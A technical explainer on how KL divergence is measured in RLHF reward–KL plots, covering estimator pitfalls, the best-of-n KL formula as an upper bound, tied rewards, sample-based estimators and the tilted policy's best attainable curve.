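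Averaging over the reference model's responses gives the KL in the wrong direction. The error is obvious when the result is infinite, as for "always C", but for the lopsided shift it only changes the KL from 0.40 to 0.37 nats. Papers also name the two directions inconsistently. Hu (2025), in *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods*, uses "reverse" KL for the direction usually plotted, while *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* uses "forward" for the same direction. It is clearer to state which model wrote the responses.

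A related mistake is to apply the right formula to responses from the wrong model. With k1, this often gives a negative average, such as −0.27 for the full shift when the responses come from the reference model. Over the same responses, k3 averages 0.36, which looks plausible but is wrong. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 stays nonnegative on text from any source other than the trained model but no longer estimates the KL in either direction.

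The measured KL depends on the choice of prompts because drift varies from prompt to prompt. If a model drifts by 2 nats on simple questions and 10 on open-ended requests, an even mix gives an average of 6 nats, while a set with 80% simple questions gives 3.6. Training logs cover prompts the model has trained on, where its drift may differ from its drift on new ones. All the policies on a plot should therefore be evaluated on the same held-out prompts.

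Sampling temperature sharpens the next-token distribution when it is below 1 and flattens it when it is above 1, so changing it changes the policy. The table shows the effect on the full shift, treating each response as a single token.

| How the full shift is measured | Result (nats) |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1 for both models | 0.27 |
| Samples at temperature 0.7, both models' probabilities at 1 | 0.38 |
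| Tuned model at 0.7, reference model at 1 | 0.39 |
| Temperature 0.7 for both models | 0.55 |
| Greedy decoding for the tuned model, reference model at 1 | 1.61 |

The second row uses probabilities from a different distribution than the one that produced the samples, so it is not the KL of any policy. The other rows are all correct KL values, but for different pairs of policies. Temperatures differ in practice. Hugging Face's PPO program defaults to 0.7, while the experiments with DAR, the method from *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, used 0.9. The KL should describe the policy whose reward is on the vertical axis, so the tuned model's temperature should match the one used in the reward evaluation. The reference model should keep one temperature across the whole plot, including when it generates the best-of-n samples.

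Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which in this example turns the full shift into "always C". The effect is much larger for real text. With greedy decoding, the policy gives a single response with certainty, so its KL is minus the log of the reference model's probability for that response. If the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.6 on average (as a geometric mean), a 300-token response has a KL of about 153 nats. Averaging the ordinary log-ratio over greedy responses gives a much smaller number (0.92 in the example), but that average isn't a KL.

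### The horizontal axes of two 2026 papers

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* plots a blended KL for DAR, which is α times the KL from the initial model plus 1 − α times the KL from the current policy (the version that generated the latest batch). The frontier plots use α = 0.1, so the KL from the initial model gets only a tenth of the weight. A policy 10 nats from the initial model and 0.1 nats from the current policy would appear at 1.09 nats.

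Measuring the saved DAR models' KL from the initial model alone would make it comparable with the other methods' KL, without any new training. DAR's peak rewards do not depend on how KL is measured, and they were higher than the other methods' on summarization and helpfulness and about the same on harmlessness. The evidence that DAR can reach a high reward is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does so with less drift from the initial model.

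In *Beyond Importance Sampling*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model with responses capped at 256 tokens. They report KL values of 0.079 for DPO, 0.364 for RGPO (their own method), 0.434 for PPO and 0.778 for GRPO, but do not state whether these are per token or per response.

If the values are per response, every model drifted less than best-of-5, whose KL is 0.81 nats by the formula. That is believable for 400 training steps with small batches and a low learning rate. If they are per token, the KL over a full 256-token response would be 93 nats for RGPO and 199 for GRPO, which is hard to believe for such a short run. On the other hand, the paper's formula for the drift between successive policies averages k3 over single actions, which in a language model are usually tokens. Neither unit explains why GRPO's KL is already about 0.25 at the first step, when the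 model should still be almost identical to the reference.

The unit matters even for comparisons within the paper. RGPO's KL is 16% lower than PPO's, and Sun and colleagues count this as an advantage of their method. If the values are per token and RGPO's responses are 20% longer than PPO's, RGPO's KL per response is slightly higher.

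## Working out the KL of best-of-n sampling

The procedure for measuring a trained model's KL doesn't work for best-of-n, because it uses the tuned network's log-probabilities and best-of-n has no tuned network. The reference model gives the probability of drawing a response in a single sample, but the probability that best-of-n returns that response also depends on how many other responses would outscore it.

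Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability for the case where no two responses share a reward. Let F(y) be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the share that score strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y or something worse only if all n draws score no higher than y, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability of something worse leaves

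π_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

In the three-response example, where the reference model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, F is 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Best-of-2 therefore returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36, and its KL is 0.14 nats. For a real language model, F is unknown, and estimating it takes a very large number of samples because best-of-n mostly returns responses near the top of the reward range, which the reference model rarely produces. Most papers have used a formula instead.

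### Deriving the formula

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so replacing each reward with its rank changes nothing. Let u be the share of the reference model's responses that a given response outscores. Suppose the model has so many possible responses that each one has a negligible probability, and that no two share a reward. Then u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for a single draw, with a density of 1 everywhere. The KL follows in a few steps:

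1. The highest of n independent draws falls below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ.
2. The density of the highest draw is the derivative of that, n·uⁿ⁻¹.
3. The log-ratio of best-of-n to the reference model at rank u is therefore log n + (n−1) log u.
4. Over the responses that best-of-n returns, log u averages ∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log u du, which is −1/n.
5. The average log-ratio, which is the KL, is log n − (n−1)/n.

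| n | 2 | 4 | 16 | 128 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL by the formula (nats) | 0.19 | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.86 | 5.91 | 10.0 |

For large n, the KL of best-of-n is almost exactly log n − 1. Picking at random from the top 1/n of responses would give a KL of log n. Best-of-n's KL is about 1 nat lower because, for large n, about 37% of the responses it returns come from below the top 1/n. Each doubling of n adds about 0.7 nats, so reaching 20 nats would require n to be about 1.3 billion.

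The formula depends only on n, not on the prompt, the reward model or the language model. A researcher can calculate a KL of 1.84 nats for best-of-16 without measuring anything, which helps explain why the formula became widely used.

### How the formula spread

Stiennon and colleagues used the formula, without giving a derivation, to list the KL of ten best-of-n policies, from 1.2 nats at n = 8 to 5.2 nats at n = 512. They drew the samples at a temperature of 0.7, and the formula gives the KL from the distribution that was sampled. If the other points on a plot show KL from the reference model at temperature 1, the best-of-n points need a correction. The amount to add is the average, over the returned responses, of the log-ratio of the reference model's probability at temperature 0.7 to its probability at temperature 1.

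OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, says the formula is exact if the distribution has no point masses, which are single outcomes with a probability above zero. Every response a language model can produce is a point mass, so the condition never strictly holds. Using the formula in practice therefore means assuming that the n draws will almost never include the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues note that the original derivation left this assumption implicit.

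Later papers mostly dropped the condition. Gao and colleagues used the formula to place all their best-of-n results on the horizontal axis. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) lists 3.17 nats for best-of-64 in the same column as KL values estimated from samples for fine-tuned models, such as 0.55 nats for a model trained on human summaries. The column therefore mixes estimates of the KL with a number that was later shown to be only an upper bound.

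### Why it is only an upper bound

The proof starts by dividing a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per response, ordered from lowest reward to highest, with each segment as long as the response's probability under the reference model. In the three-response example, A covers 0 to 0.5, B covers 0.5 to 0.8, and C covers 0.8 to 1. Sampling from the reference model is the same as picking a uniformly random point on the line and returning the response whose segment contains it. Best-of-n is the same as picking n such points independently and returning the response for the rightmost one.

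Both policies therefore apply the same rule, "return the response at this point", to different distributions of points. The formula gives the exact KL between those two distributions. By the data processing inequality, applying the same rule to both can't increase the KL. The rule can only discard information, because different points that lead to the same response become indistinguishable.

The chain rule for KL shows how much the rule discards. The KL between the points splits into two parts: the KL between the responses, and the average KL between positions within a segment. Rearranging gives

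formula − true KL = Σ π_n(y) · KL within the segment of y.

Within a segment, the reference model's points are spread evenly, while best-of-n's points crowd towards the right-hand end. The formula includes the KL from this crowding, which is never negative, so the formula is never below the true KL. For best-of-2 in the three-response example, it gives 0.19 nats, while the true value is 0.14. The extra 0.05 nats comes from crowding within segments, which doesn't affect which response is selected. The bound holds for each prompt, so it also holds for an average over prompts.

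### Short answers and tied rewards

Beirami and colleagues show how badly the formula can fail with a model that has only two possible responses, each with probability 1/2. The better one has reward 1 and the worse one reward 0. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The true KL is

log 2 − h(1/2ⁿ),

where h(x) = −x log x − (1−x) log(1−x) is the entropy of a two-way choice. Entropy is never negative, so the KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. At that point the policy always gives the better response, and no amount of further sampling can change it. The formula keeps growing regardless.

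Tied rewards cause the same failure even when the model never repeats itself. Suppose that a program marks solutions to a maths problem as right or wrong, and that the reference model is right with probability p. There may be millions of ways to word a correct solution, so the n draws are all different. But the correct ones all have the same reward, and best-of-n has to choose among them at random. It returns a correct solution with probability q = 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, and it leaves the relative probabilities of the correct solutions as they were. Only the split between right and wrong changes, so the KL is

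q log(q/p) + (1−q) log[(1−q)/(1−p)].

With p = 0.25 and n = 16, q is 0.99 and the KL is 1.32 nats. As n grows, the KL approaches log 4, or 1.39 nats.

| n | Formula | True KL, two equally likely responses | True KL, right-or-wrong reward with p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 1.32 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

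The error can be even larger on a realistic mix of problems. Suppose half the problems in a test set are easy, with p = 0.9, and half are hard, with p = 0.01. At n = 16, the KL is 0.11 nats on the easy problems, where the model had little room to improve, and 0.27 nats on the hard ones, where 16 draws usually contain no correct solution and best-of-n picks a wrong answer at random. The average is 0.19 nats, about a tenth of the 1.84 that the formula gives.

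A grader that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10 also creates ties. If 10% of responses to a prompt get the top score, the KL can't exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats. Learned reward models that output a decimal number rarely give two different texts the same score, so ties matter little for them.

These results assume that the program breaks ties at random or, equivalently, takes the first of the tied responses it drew. If it always took the shortest one, it would also be selecting for length, and the KL would be higher. The KL would still not exceed the formula's value, because reward and length together would define a finer ranking.

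### How large the error can get

Beirami and colleagues bound the error from both sides. If no response has a probability above δ under the reference model, and no two share a reward, the formula is too high by at most

2n(n−1)δ.

This comes from the crowding within segments. They show that a segment of length w contributes at most 2n(n−1)w² to the error, so a slightly sharper bound replaces δ with the sum of the squared probabilities of all responses. That sum is the chance that two draws from the reference model are identical. Since n draws contain n(n−1)/2 pairs, the bound equals four times the expected number of identical pairs. Anyone who has run best-of-n can check this by counting identical pairs among the draws.

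For long responses, the bound on the error is tiny. If the most likely response to a prompt has a probability of one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats. For shorter responses, the bound is often too loose to be useful. If a model chooses evenly among 1,000 responses with different rewards, the bound at n = 1,000 is 1,998 nats, but the actual error is about 0.04 nats. At n = 10,000, the actual error is 1.3 nats. When responses are equally likely, as here, the formula works well until n exceeds the number of possible responses.

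The bound as stated fails when different responses have the same reward. In the maths example, δ may be almost zero, yet the error at n = 16 is 0.52 nats. Treating all responses with the same reward as one response fixes this. It leaves the KL unchanged if ties are broken at random, and the bound then depends on the chance that two draws have equal rewards, not the chance that they are identical.

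Beirami and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the formula's error. If ε is the reference model's probability for the highest-reward response and n is much larger than 1/ε, the error grows at least as fast as log(nε), apart from lower-order terms. Best-of-n raises the probability of the top response by a larger factor than that of any other response, and this factor can't exceed 1/ε because no probability exceeds 1. The true KL therefore never exceeds log(1/ε), while the formula keeps growing as log n. With ε = 0.25 and n = 1,000, the error is 4.5 nats, more than three times the true KL.

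How soon the KL finally levels off depends on how probable the best response is, so a small set of possible responses doesn't guarantee that it happens early. One of Beirami and colleagues' test cases has five possible responses, of which the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. The KL first levels off near log 4, when best-of-n almost always returns the second-best response, and rises again once n is large enough for the best one to appear among the samples. At n = 1,000 the KL is about 1.8 nats, while the formula gives 5.9. It eventually reaches 9.2 nats.

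### Estimating the KL from samples

Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator that needs only the reference model's probability for the response that best-of-n returned. Call that probability ε_n. The estimate is the following expression, evaluated at ε = ε_n:

d_n(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n−1) log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] · log{[1 − (1−ε)ⁿ]/ε}

The expression divides the line from 0 to 1 at 1 − ε. It treats everything to the right as a single response, the best one, and computes its contribution exactly, which gives the second term. It treats everything to the left as continuous, as the original formula does, which gives the first. The result is sensible at both extremes:

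- When nε is far below 1, repeated draws are unlikely, and d_n(ε) reduces to log n − (n−1)/n.
- When nε is far above 1, best-of-n almost always returns the top response, and d_n(ε) reduces to log(1/ε), the true limit.

If ε is the probability of the best possible response, d_n(ε) is a proven upper bound on the KL. But the best possible response is unknown in practice, so the estimator uses the probability of the returned response instead and averages over many runs. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that this average is also never below the true KL. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests. They prove that each individual estimate lies between zero and the value given by the original formula.

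In the three-response example at n = 16, best-of-n sampling returns C 97% of the time, and the estimate is 1.49 nats. In nearly all other cases it returns B, and the estimate is 1.18 nats. The average estimate is 1.49 nats, compared with a true KL of 1.47 and a formula value of 1.84.

Because each estimate lies between zero and the formula's value, its standard deviation is at most half that value. For best-of-128, averaging 512 runs on one prompt gives a standard error below 0.09 nats. The estimates vary most when a rare response has a very high reward, since they then depend on whether a run samples that response.

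A simpler estimator averages log{[1 − (1−ε_n)ⁿ]/ε_n}. Beirami and colleagues prove that this average is never below the true KL, but it is almost 1 nat too high when repeats are rare. To get a guarantee without relying on the conjecture, one can compute this average for each prompt and use either it or the formula, whichever is smaller.

The tests on artificial distributions are convincing. They included uniform distributions over 10 to 10,000 responses and two cases chosen to be difficult, one of them the five-response case above, and the average estimate followed the true KL closely in all of them. The tests on a real model are more limited. Beirami and colleagues used Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, on four hand-picked instructions and four translation prompts. On "What is the capital of France?" the formula was clearly too high by an n of about 20, while the estimator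 stayed close to the proven upper bound. But one of the two rewards was the response's log-probability under the reference model, which makes the most likely response the best one, and that is the worst case for the formula. The other reward was brevity, which gives all responses of the same length the same score. Neither resembles a learned reward model, so the tests don't show how large the error is in ordinary use.

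The estimator also doesn't handle ties. On the maths problem each solution has a tiny probability, so the estimator gives the original formula's value, 1.84 nats, instead of 1.32. With a right-or-wrong reward it's better to estimate the success rate p for each prompt and use the expression for q and p.

In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) offer a more general way to deal with ties. They study soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(reward/λ). As λ approaches zero it becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as n grows at a fixed λ it approaches the tilted policy. Their upper bound on the KL uses only the rewards. It is log n minus the entropy of the n selection probabilities, averaged over batches of n responses.

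For ordinary best-of-n with random tie-breaking, this bound is the average of log(n/k), where k is the number of responses tied for first place. On the maths problem with p = 0.25 and n = 16, the bound is 1.46 nats, which is much closer to the true KL of 1.32 than the formula's value is. Without ties, k is always 1 and the bound is log n, which is worse than the formula.

Phan and colleagues pair this with a lower bound. They compare a response that the procedure returned with n − 1 fresh draws from the reference model and record its chance of selection. They average that chance over many fresh sets and multiply by n to estimate the ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the reference model's. The logarithm of this estimate, averaged over many returned responses, is on average no higher than the true KL, and it approaches the true KL as the number of fresh sets and returned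 responses grows. The method requires much more sampling but no new training, and the draws can be reused. Phan and colleagues checked the upper bound on a set of eight possible outcomes, where they could compute the KL exactly, and it followed the exact value closely over a range of n and λ.

### Continuous outputs, other divergences and blocks

Beirami and colleagues' proof assumes that the number of possible responses is finite and that no two have the same reward, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) points out. Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) builds on an earlier version of Beirami and colleagues' paper and removes both restrictions. Mroueh replaces the uniform draws with exponentially distributed ones, which have the same ordering, and then applies the data processing inequality.

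Mroueh requires only that some random procedure can turn a reward back into a response, and that the same procedure works for both the reference model and best-of-n, so rewards need not be unique. Random tie-breaking satisfies this because best-of-n then chooses among responses with the same reward in the same proportions as the reference model. The proof also covers continuous outputs, such as images from a diffusion model. For these, the formula is exact if each output has a different reward and the rewards have no gaps or point masses.

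The same method gives upper bounds for other measures of drift:

| Measure | Upper bound for best-of-n | At n = 16 | At n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, averaged over best-of-n's responses | log n − (n−1)/n | 1.84 | 3.86 |
| KL, averaged over the reference model's responses | n − 1 − log n | 12.2 | 122 |
| Chi-squared divergence | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 7.3 | 63 |

The KL bound grows with log n in the usual direction but almost in proportion to n in the reverse direction, because best-of-n makes the reference model's low-scoring responses extremely rare. A plot with the usual KL on its axis therefore makes large values of n look like a smaller departure from the reference model than a plot with the reverse KL would.

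Beirami and colleagues extend the bound to blockwise best-of-n, which draws n candidates for the next block of tokens, keeps the highest-scoring one, and continues from there. Its KL is at most the formula's value times the expected number of blocks. With n = 4 and ten blocks per response, the bound is 6.4 nats. Ordinary best-of-n would need an n of about 1,600 to reach the same value.

### The win rate of best-of-n

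Best-of-n's win rate against the reference model also has an upper bound, n/(n+1). Suppose we draw n + 1 responses from the reference model, use best-of-n to pick one of the first n, and compare that pick with the last response. Each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so the last one wins with probability 1/(n+1). The bound is 80% at n = 4 and 94% at n = 16.

Repeated responses and tied rewards lower the actual win rate, because a tie counts as half a win. In the two-response example, the win rate cannot exceed 75%, because even a policy that always gives the better response ties with the reference model half the time. If the best response has probability ε, the win rate approaches 1 − ε/2 as n grows, instead of 100%. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate falls short of n/(n+1) by at most (n−1)δ/2, a much tighter guarantee than the one for KL.

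Combining the two formulas gives a win rate–KL curve without any measurements. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the true best-of-n curve never rises above this one. In the maths example, the combined curve gives a win rate of about 90% at 1.32 nats, but best-of-16 achieves 87% at that KL. The combined curve can therefore make best-of-n look better than it is, even though the KL formula alone makes it look worse.

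### What the error does to a plot

Published plots usually measure the reward or win rate of best-of-n but calculate its KL from the formula. Because the formula can overstate the KL, points may lie too far to the right, though their heights are correct. Beirami and colleagues conclude that the true tradeoff is at least as good as the plotted one. The formula remains useful as an upper bound, which is how recent theoretical work such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) cites it. It's also safe for choosing n under a KL limit, since the true KL won't exceed the formula's value.

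If best-of-n comes out ahead of another method on the plot, correcting its KL can only widen its lead, so Stiennon and colleagues' finding that PPO had drifted further than best-of-n at the same reward still holds. If best-of-n loses, the correction can reverse the result. Suppose a DPO model solves the maths problem 99% of the time at a KL of 1.5 nats. Best-of-16 has the same success rate, and the formula puts its KL at 1.84 nats, so DPO appears to have drifted less. But the true KL of best-of-16 is 1.32 nats, which means DPO has drifted further.

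For essays, stories and long chat responses scored by a learned reward model, the error in the formula log n − (n − 1)/n is negligible at any practical n. It is large for yes-or-no questions, classification, short factual answers and anything else with a right-or-wrong reward. Many prompt sets contain both kinds. Suppose half the prompts in a set need long answers, and the other half have a best answer with probability 0.25 under the reference model. The average KL of best-of-128 is then about 2.6 nats, not the 3.86 given by the formula. Since the error differs between prompts, KL should be estimated for each prompt and then averaged.

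## Computing the best reward any method could reach at each KL

A plot of measured policies can show that one method beats another, but not how close either comes to the highest reward possible at its KL. For a given reward and reference model, the best attainable curve is the highest expected reward that any policy could reach at each KL. Researchers can estimate it before they train anything.

### The tilted policy

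The curve comes from the objective that PPO and DPO share, expected reward minus λ times the KL from the reference. For a single prompt, the exact solution is the tilted policy,

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z is the average of exp(r(y)/λ) over the reference model's responses. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that this policy is optimal by rearranging the objective:

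1. Take the logarithm of the definition and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = λ log[π_λ(y)/π_ref(y)] + λ log Z.
2. Put this expression into the objective for an arbitrary policy π. The penalty subtracts λ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so the reference probabilities cancel.
3. Average over the responses of π. The result is

expected reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π_λ).

The last term contains the KL of π from the tilted policy, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The tilted policy therefore scores λ log Z, and every other policy scores lower by λ times its KL from the tilted policy.

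Each tilted policy therefore lies on the best attainable curve. If the tilted policy for some λ has a KL of 2 nats, no other policy can earn more reward at 2 nats or less. Such a policy would score higher on the penalized objective, which the tilted policy already maximizes. As λ falls from very large values towards zero, the tilted policy's KL rises continuously from 0 to log(1/ε), where ε is the reference model's probability of giving a top-scoring response. Varying λ traces the curve up to log(1/ε), beyond which it is flat. Before that point, the slope equals λ, which falls as KL rises, so each extra nat adds less reward than the one before. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the limit also applies to methods such as best-of-n that never use the penalized objective.

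In the three-response example, the full shift multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by 0.4, 1 and 2.5. The multiplier grows by a factor of 2.5 with each extra point of reward, so the full shift is the tilted policy with λ = 1/log 2.5, or about 1.09. Its reward of 1.3 is therefore the highest possible at its KL of 0.27 nats. The lopsided shift reaches the same reward at a KL 0.12 nats higher, and its KL from the full shift is also 0.12 nats. The identity implies that these two amounts are equal for any policy with the same reward as the tilted policy.

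If a policy has the same KL as the tilted policy, its reward is lower by λ times its KL from the tilted policy. Yang and colleagues infer that a policy whose reward is within g of the best at that KL is at most g/λ nats from the tilted policy. Two methods that come very close to the curve at the same KL must therefore produce similar responses. This guarantee weakens at high KL, where λ is small.

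### Two ways to write the gain

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the reward that the tilted policy gains over the reference model. They start from the formula for r(y) in step 1 and average it twice. Over the tilted policy's responses, the average is λ · KL(π_λ ‖ π_ref) + λ log Z. Over the reference model's responses, it is −λ · KL(π_ref ‖ π_λ) + λ log Z. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

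gain = λ · [KL(π_λ ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_λ)].

For the full shift, both KLs are 0.275 nats. Their sum is 0.55, and multiplying it by 1.09 gives the gain of 0.6. The formula holds only for tilted policies, and we can't yet use it to compute the curve because both KLs depend on the tilted policy, which nobody has.

Sampling from the tilted policy directly is hopeless for a language model. Khalaf and colleagues explain that choosing even one token correctly would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text. But an average over the tilted policy is just a weighted average over the reference model, with weights exp(r(y)/λ)/Z. The gain is therefore also equal to a covariance under the reference model:

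gain = Cov( r(y), exp(r(y)/λ)/Z ).

This calculation needs only responses from the reference model and their scores. The first r(y) can also be a different reward from the one in the exponent. If the first is a gold reward and the exponent uses a proxy, the covariance gives the gold reward that the proxy's tilted policy would gain. Developers can therefore compare candidate reward models without training a policy on each.

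### Estimating the curve from reference samples

The procedure that follows from this uses the same draws and scores as best-of-n:

1. For each prompt, draw n responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Pick a value of λ and give each response the weight exp(reward/λ).
3. Compute the weighted average reward. Subtract the plain average to get the estimated gain.
4. Divide the weighted average reward by λ and subtract the logarithm of the average weight. This is the estimated KL.
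5. Average the gains and the KLs over prompts to get one point on the curve.
6. Repeat from step 2 with other values of λ, reusing the same responses.

When the proxy and gold rewards differ, the calculation should weight by the proxy reward and average the gold reward. The definition in Monteiro Paes et al. swaps the two in one term, though their proof uses them correctly. The swap makes no difference when there is only one reward.

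They tested the estimators on a summarization task and a safety task and report that fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt are typically enough. For the final curves, they drew 10,000 responses per prompt and varied λ from 0.01 to 10. Best-of-n was close to the curve, while PPO, GRPO and DPO were below it. They acknowledge that the estimates converge slowly when λ is small, because a few high-scoring responses then receive nearly all the weight.

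This problem grows quickly with KL. For one prompt with 10,000 responses and normally distributed rewards, the variance formula gives the KL estimate a standard error of 0.01 nats at a true KL of 0.5 nats, 0.27 at 2 nats and 4.1 at 4 nats. The estimate can't really vary as much as the last figure implies, so 10,000 responses are far too few for the formula to apply at that KL. Rewards with an upper limit are easier to handle, which may be why the published curves looked stable.

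Averaging over many prompts reduces the random error but not the bias. The KL estimate in step 4 equals log n minus the entropy of the normalized weights, so it can never exceed log n, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 responses. This is the same expression as Phan and colleagues' upper bound, given earlier, on the KL of soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n draws at random according to these weights. The weighted average in step 3 is, on average, the reward of soft best-of-n. Each estimated point therefore pairs the reward of a real policy with a KL at least as high as that policy's true KL, so on average the estimated curve lies on or below the true one.

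The bias is largest at the right-hand end of the curve. As λ approaches zero, the estimate becomes the reward of best-of-n at a KL of log n, but the actual KL of best-of-n is about log n − 1. If a team estimates the curve from 10,000 responses and also plots best-of-10,000, the best-of-n point will lie about 1 nat to the left of the end of the curve, at the same reward. Best-of-n will then seem to match or beat the theoretical limit even if it is well below the true limit. One way to check for this bias is to double the number of responses and see whether the curve rises.

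### Normally distributed rewards

If the reference model's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the curve has a simple formula. Tilting moves the whole distribution up by σ²/λ and leaves its width unchanged. The KL is σ²/(2λ²). Eliminating λ gives

gain = σ √(2 · KL).

The table compares this limit with best-of-n for σ = 1. It uses the best-of-n formula for KL, which is exact for continuous rewards like these.

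| n | KL (nats) | Gain of best-of-n | Best attainable gain | KL the tilted policy needs to match best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.56 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 5.25 |

Best-of-n gets between 91% and 94% of the possible gain. It misses the rest because it also narrows the reward distribution, which adds to the KL without raising the average. The tilted policy keeps a standard deviation of 1, while that of best-of-n is only about 0.35 at n = 1,000. Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-n by a tilted policy whose λ is roughly σ/√(2 log n). This approximation is useful for matching n to a penalty coefficient, but it ignores the narrowing.

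### When square-root curves appear and when they fail

For small KL, the square-root formula holds for almost any reward distribution, provided that extreme rewards are rare enough for Z to be finite. A slight tilt raises the mean reward by about σ²/λ and the KL by about σ²/(2λ²) nats. This fits the nearly straight lines that Bai and colleagues found when they plotted reward against the square root of KL.

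A poor method can also produce a straight line, with a lower slope, so a straight line isn't evidence that a method is optimal. At small KL, a policy on the best attainable curve has a slope of σ√2 on such a plot, where σ² is the variance of the reference model's rewards within a prompt, averaged over prompts. Comparing the measured slope with σ√2 takes little compute and needs no exponential weights.

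Bai and colleagues also wondered whether the straight line might be an upper limit. Mroueh proves that it is for sub-Gaussian rewards, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Formally, the average of exp(t · (reward − mean)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every t. The limit depends only on how the reference model's rewards are distributed, so a better training algorithm can't exceed it. Reward distributions with heavier upper tails allow larger gains.

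Bounded rewards are always sub-Gaussian, but the square root soon becomes useless for describing their curve. For rewards between 0 and R, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* gives a limit of R√(KL/2) on the gain. At 2 nats this limit equals R, the most any policy could gain anyway. On the maths problem with a right-or-wrong reward and a 25% success rate, the curve reaches its maximum gain of 0.75 at 1.39 nats and then stays flat, whereas the formula σ√(2 · KL) would predict a gain of 1.22 at 4 nats.

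Heavy upper tails cause the opposite error. Suppose rewards follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so they start at 0 and each extra point makes a response 2.7 times rarer. The best attainable gain is then 8.1 at 5.91 nats, not 3.4. At high KL, the best attainable gain grows almost in proportion to KL.

### How close best-of-n comes in theory

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses, but the best attainable curve depends on how far apart the rewards are. Let u be the share of reference responses that a given response outscores. Best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, while the tilted policy multiplies it by exp(r/λ)/Z. The two are the same if the reward is a constant plus a multiple of log u. Such rewards have a maximum and become exponentially rarer below it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that, when n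 is at least 2 and there are no ties, best-of-n is exactly a tilted policy only for rewards of this form. Best-of-n can still be close to a tilted policy when the number of responses is finite. With 100 equally likely responses and rewards of this form, best-of-10 is about 0.00002 nats from the tilted policy.

Best-of-n is also exactly optimal when the reward is right-or-wrong and ties are broken at random, because best-of-n and tilting then both change only the balance between right and wrong answers. On the maths problem, best-of-n is therefore on the best attainable curve for every n.

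For other rewards, the gap depends mostly on the upper tail:

| Reward under the reference model | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses outscored (uniform) | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Normal | 91% | 92% | 94% |
| Exponential upper tail | 68% | 72% | 80% |

*Gain of best-of-n as a share of the best attainable gain at the same KL.*

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) analyse the case in the first row in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. A policy's win rate against the reference model is its average value of u, so the policy with the highest win rate at each KL tilts the reference model by exp(c·u) for some constant c. They compare this policy's win rate with that of best-of-n at the same KL, which is n/(n+1). The gap is largest at n = 2, where the optimal policy reaches 67.6% and best-of-n reaches 66.7%.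 They conclude that best-of-n is essentially optimal, which is convincing for win rate without ties.

Their result doesn't carry over to expected reward, as the other rows show. Gui and colleagues state the relationship more carefully when they describe best-of-n as essentially the policy that reinforcement learning would produce after a particular transformation of the reward. If the original scores matter, for instance because a written rubric gives them meaning, optimizing the transformed reward is a different problem.

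*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which ordinary best-of-n falls well short of the best possible reward. Three responses have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The third response, rare but much better than the others, is the discrete version of a heavy upper tail. Best-of-n stays visibly below the curve until n is about 50. At n = 10 it gets 74% of the gain possible at the same KL. It raises the probability of the middle response from 0.20 to 0.54, because that response is usually selected when the best one isn't sampled. The tilted policy with the same KL lowers the middle response to 0.13 and raises the best one to 0.62.

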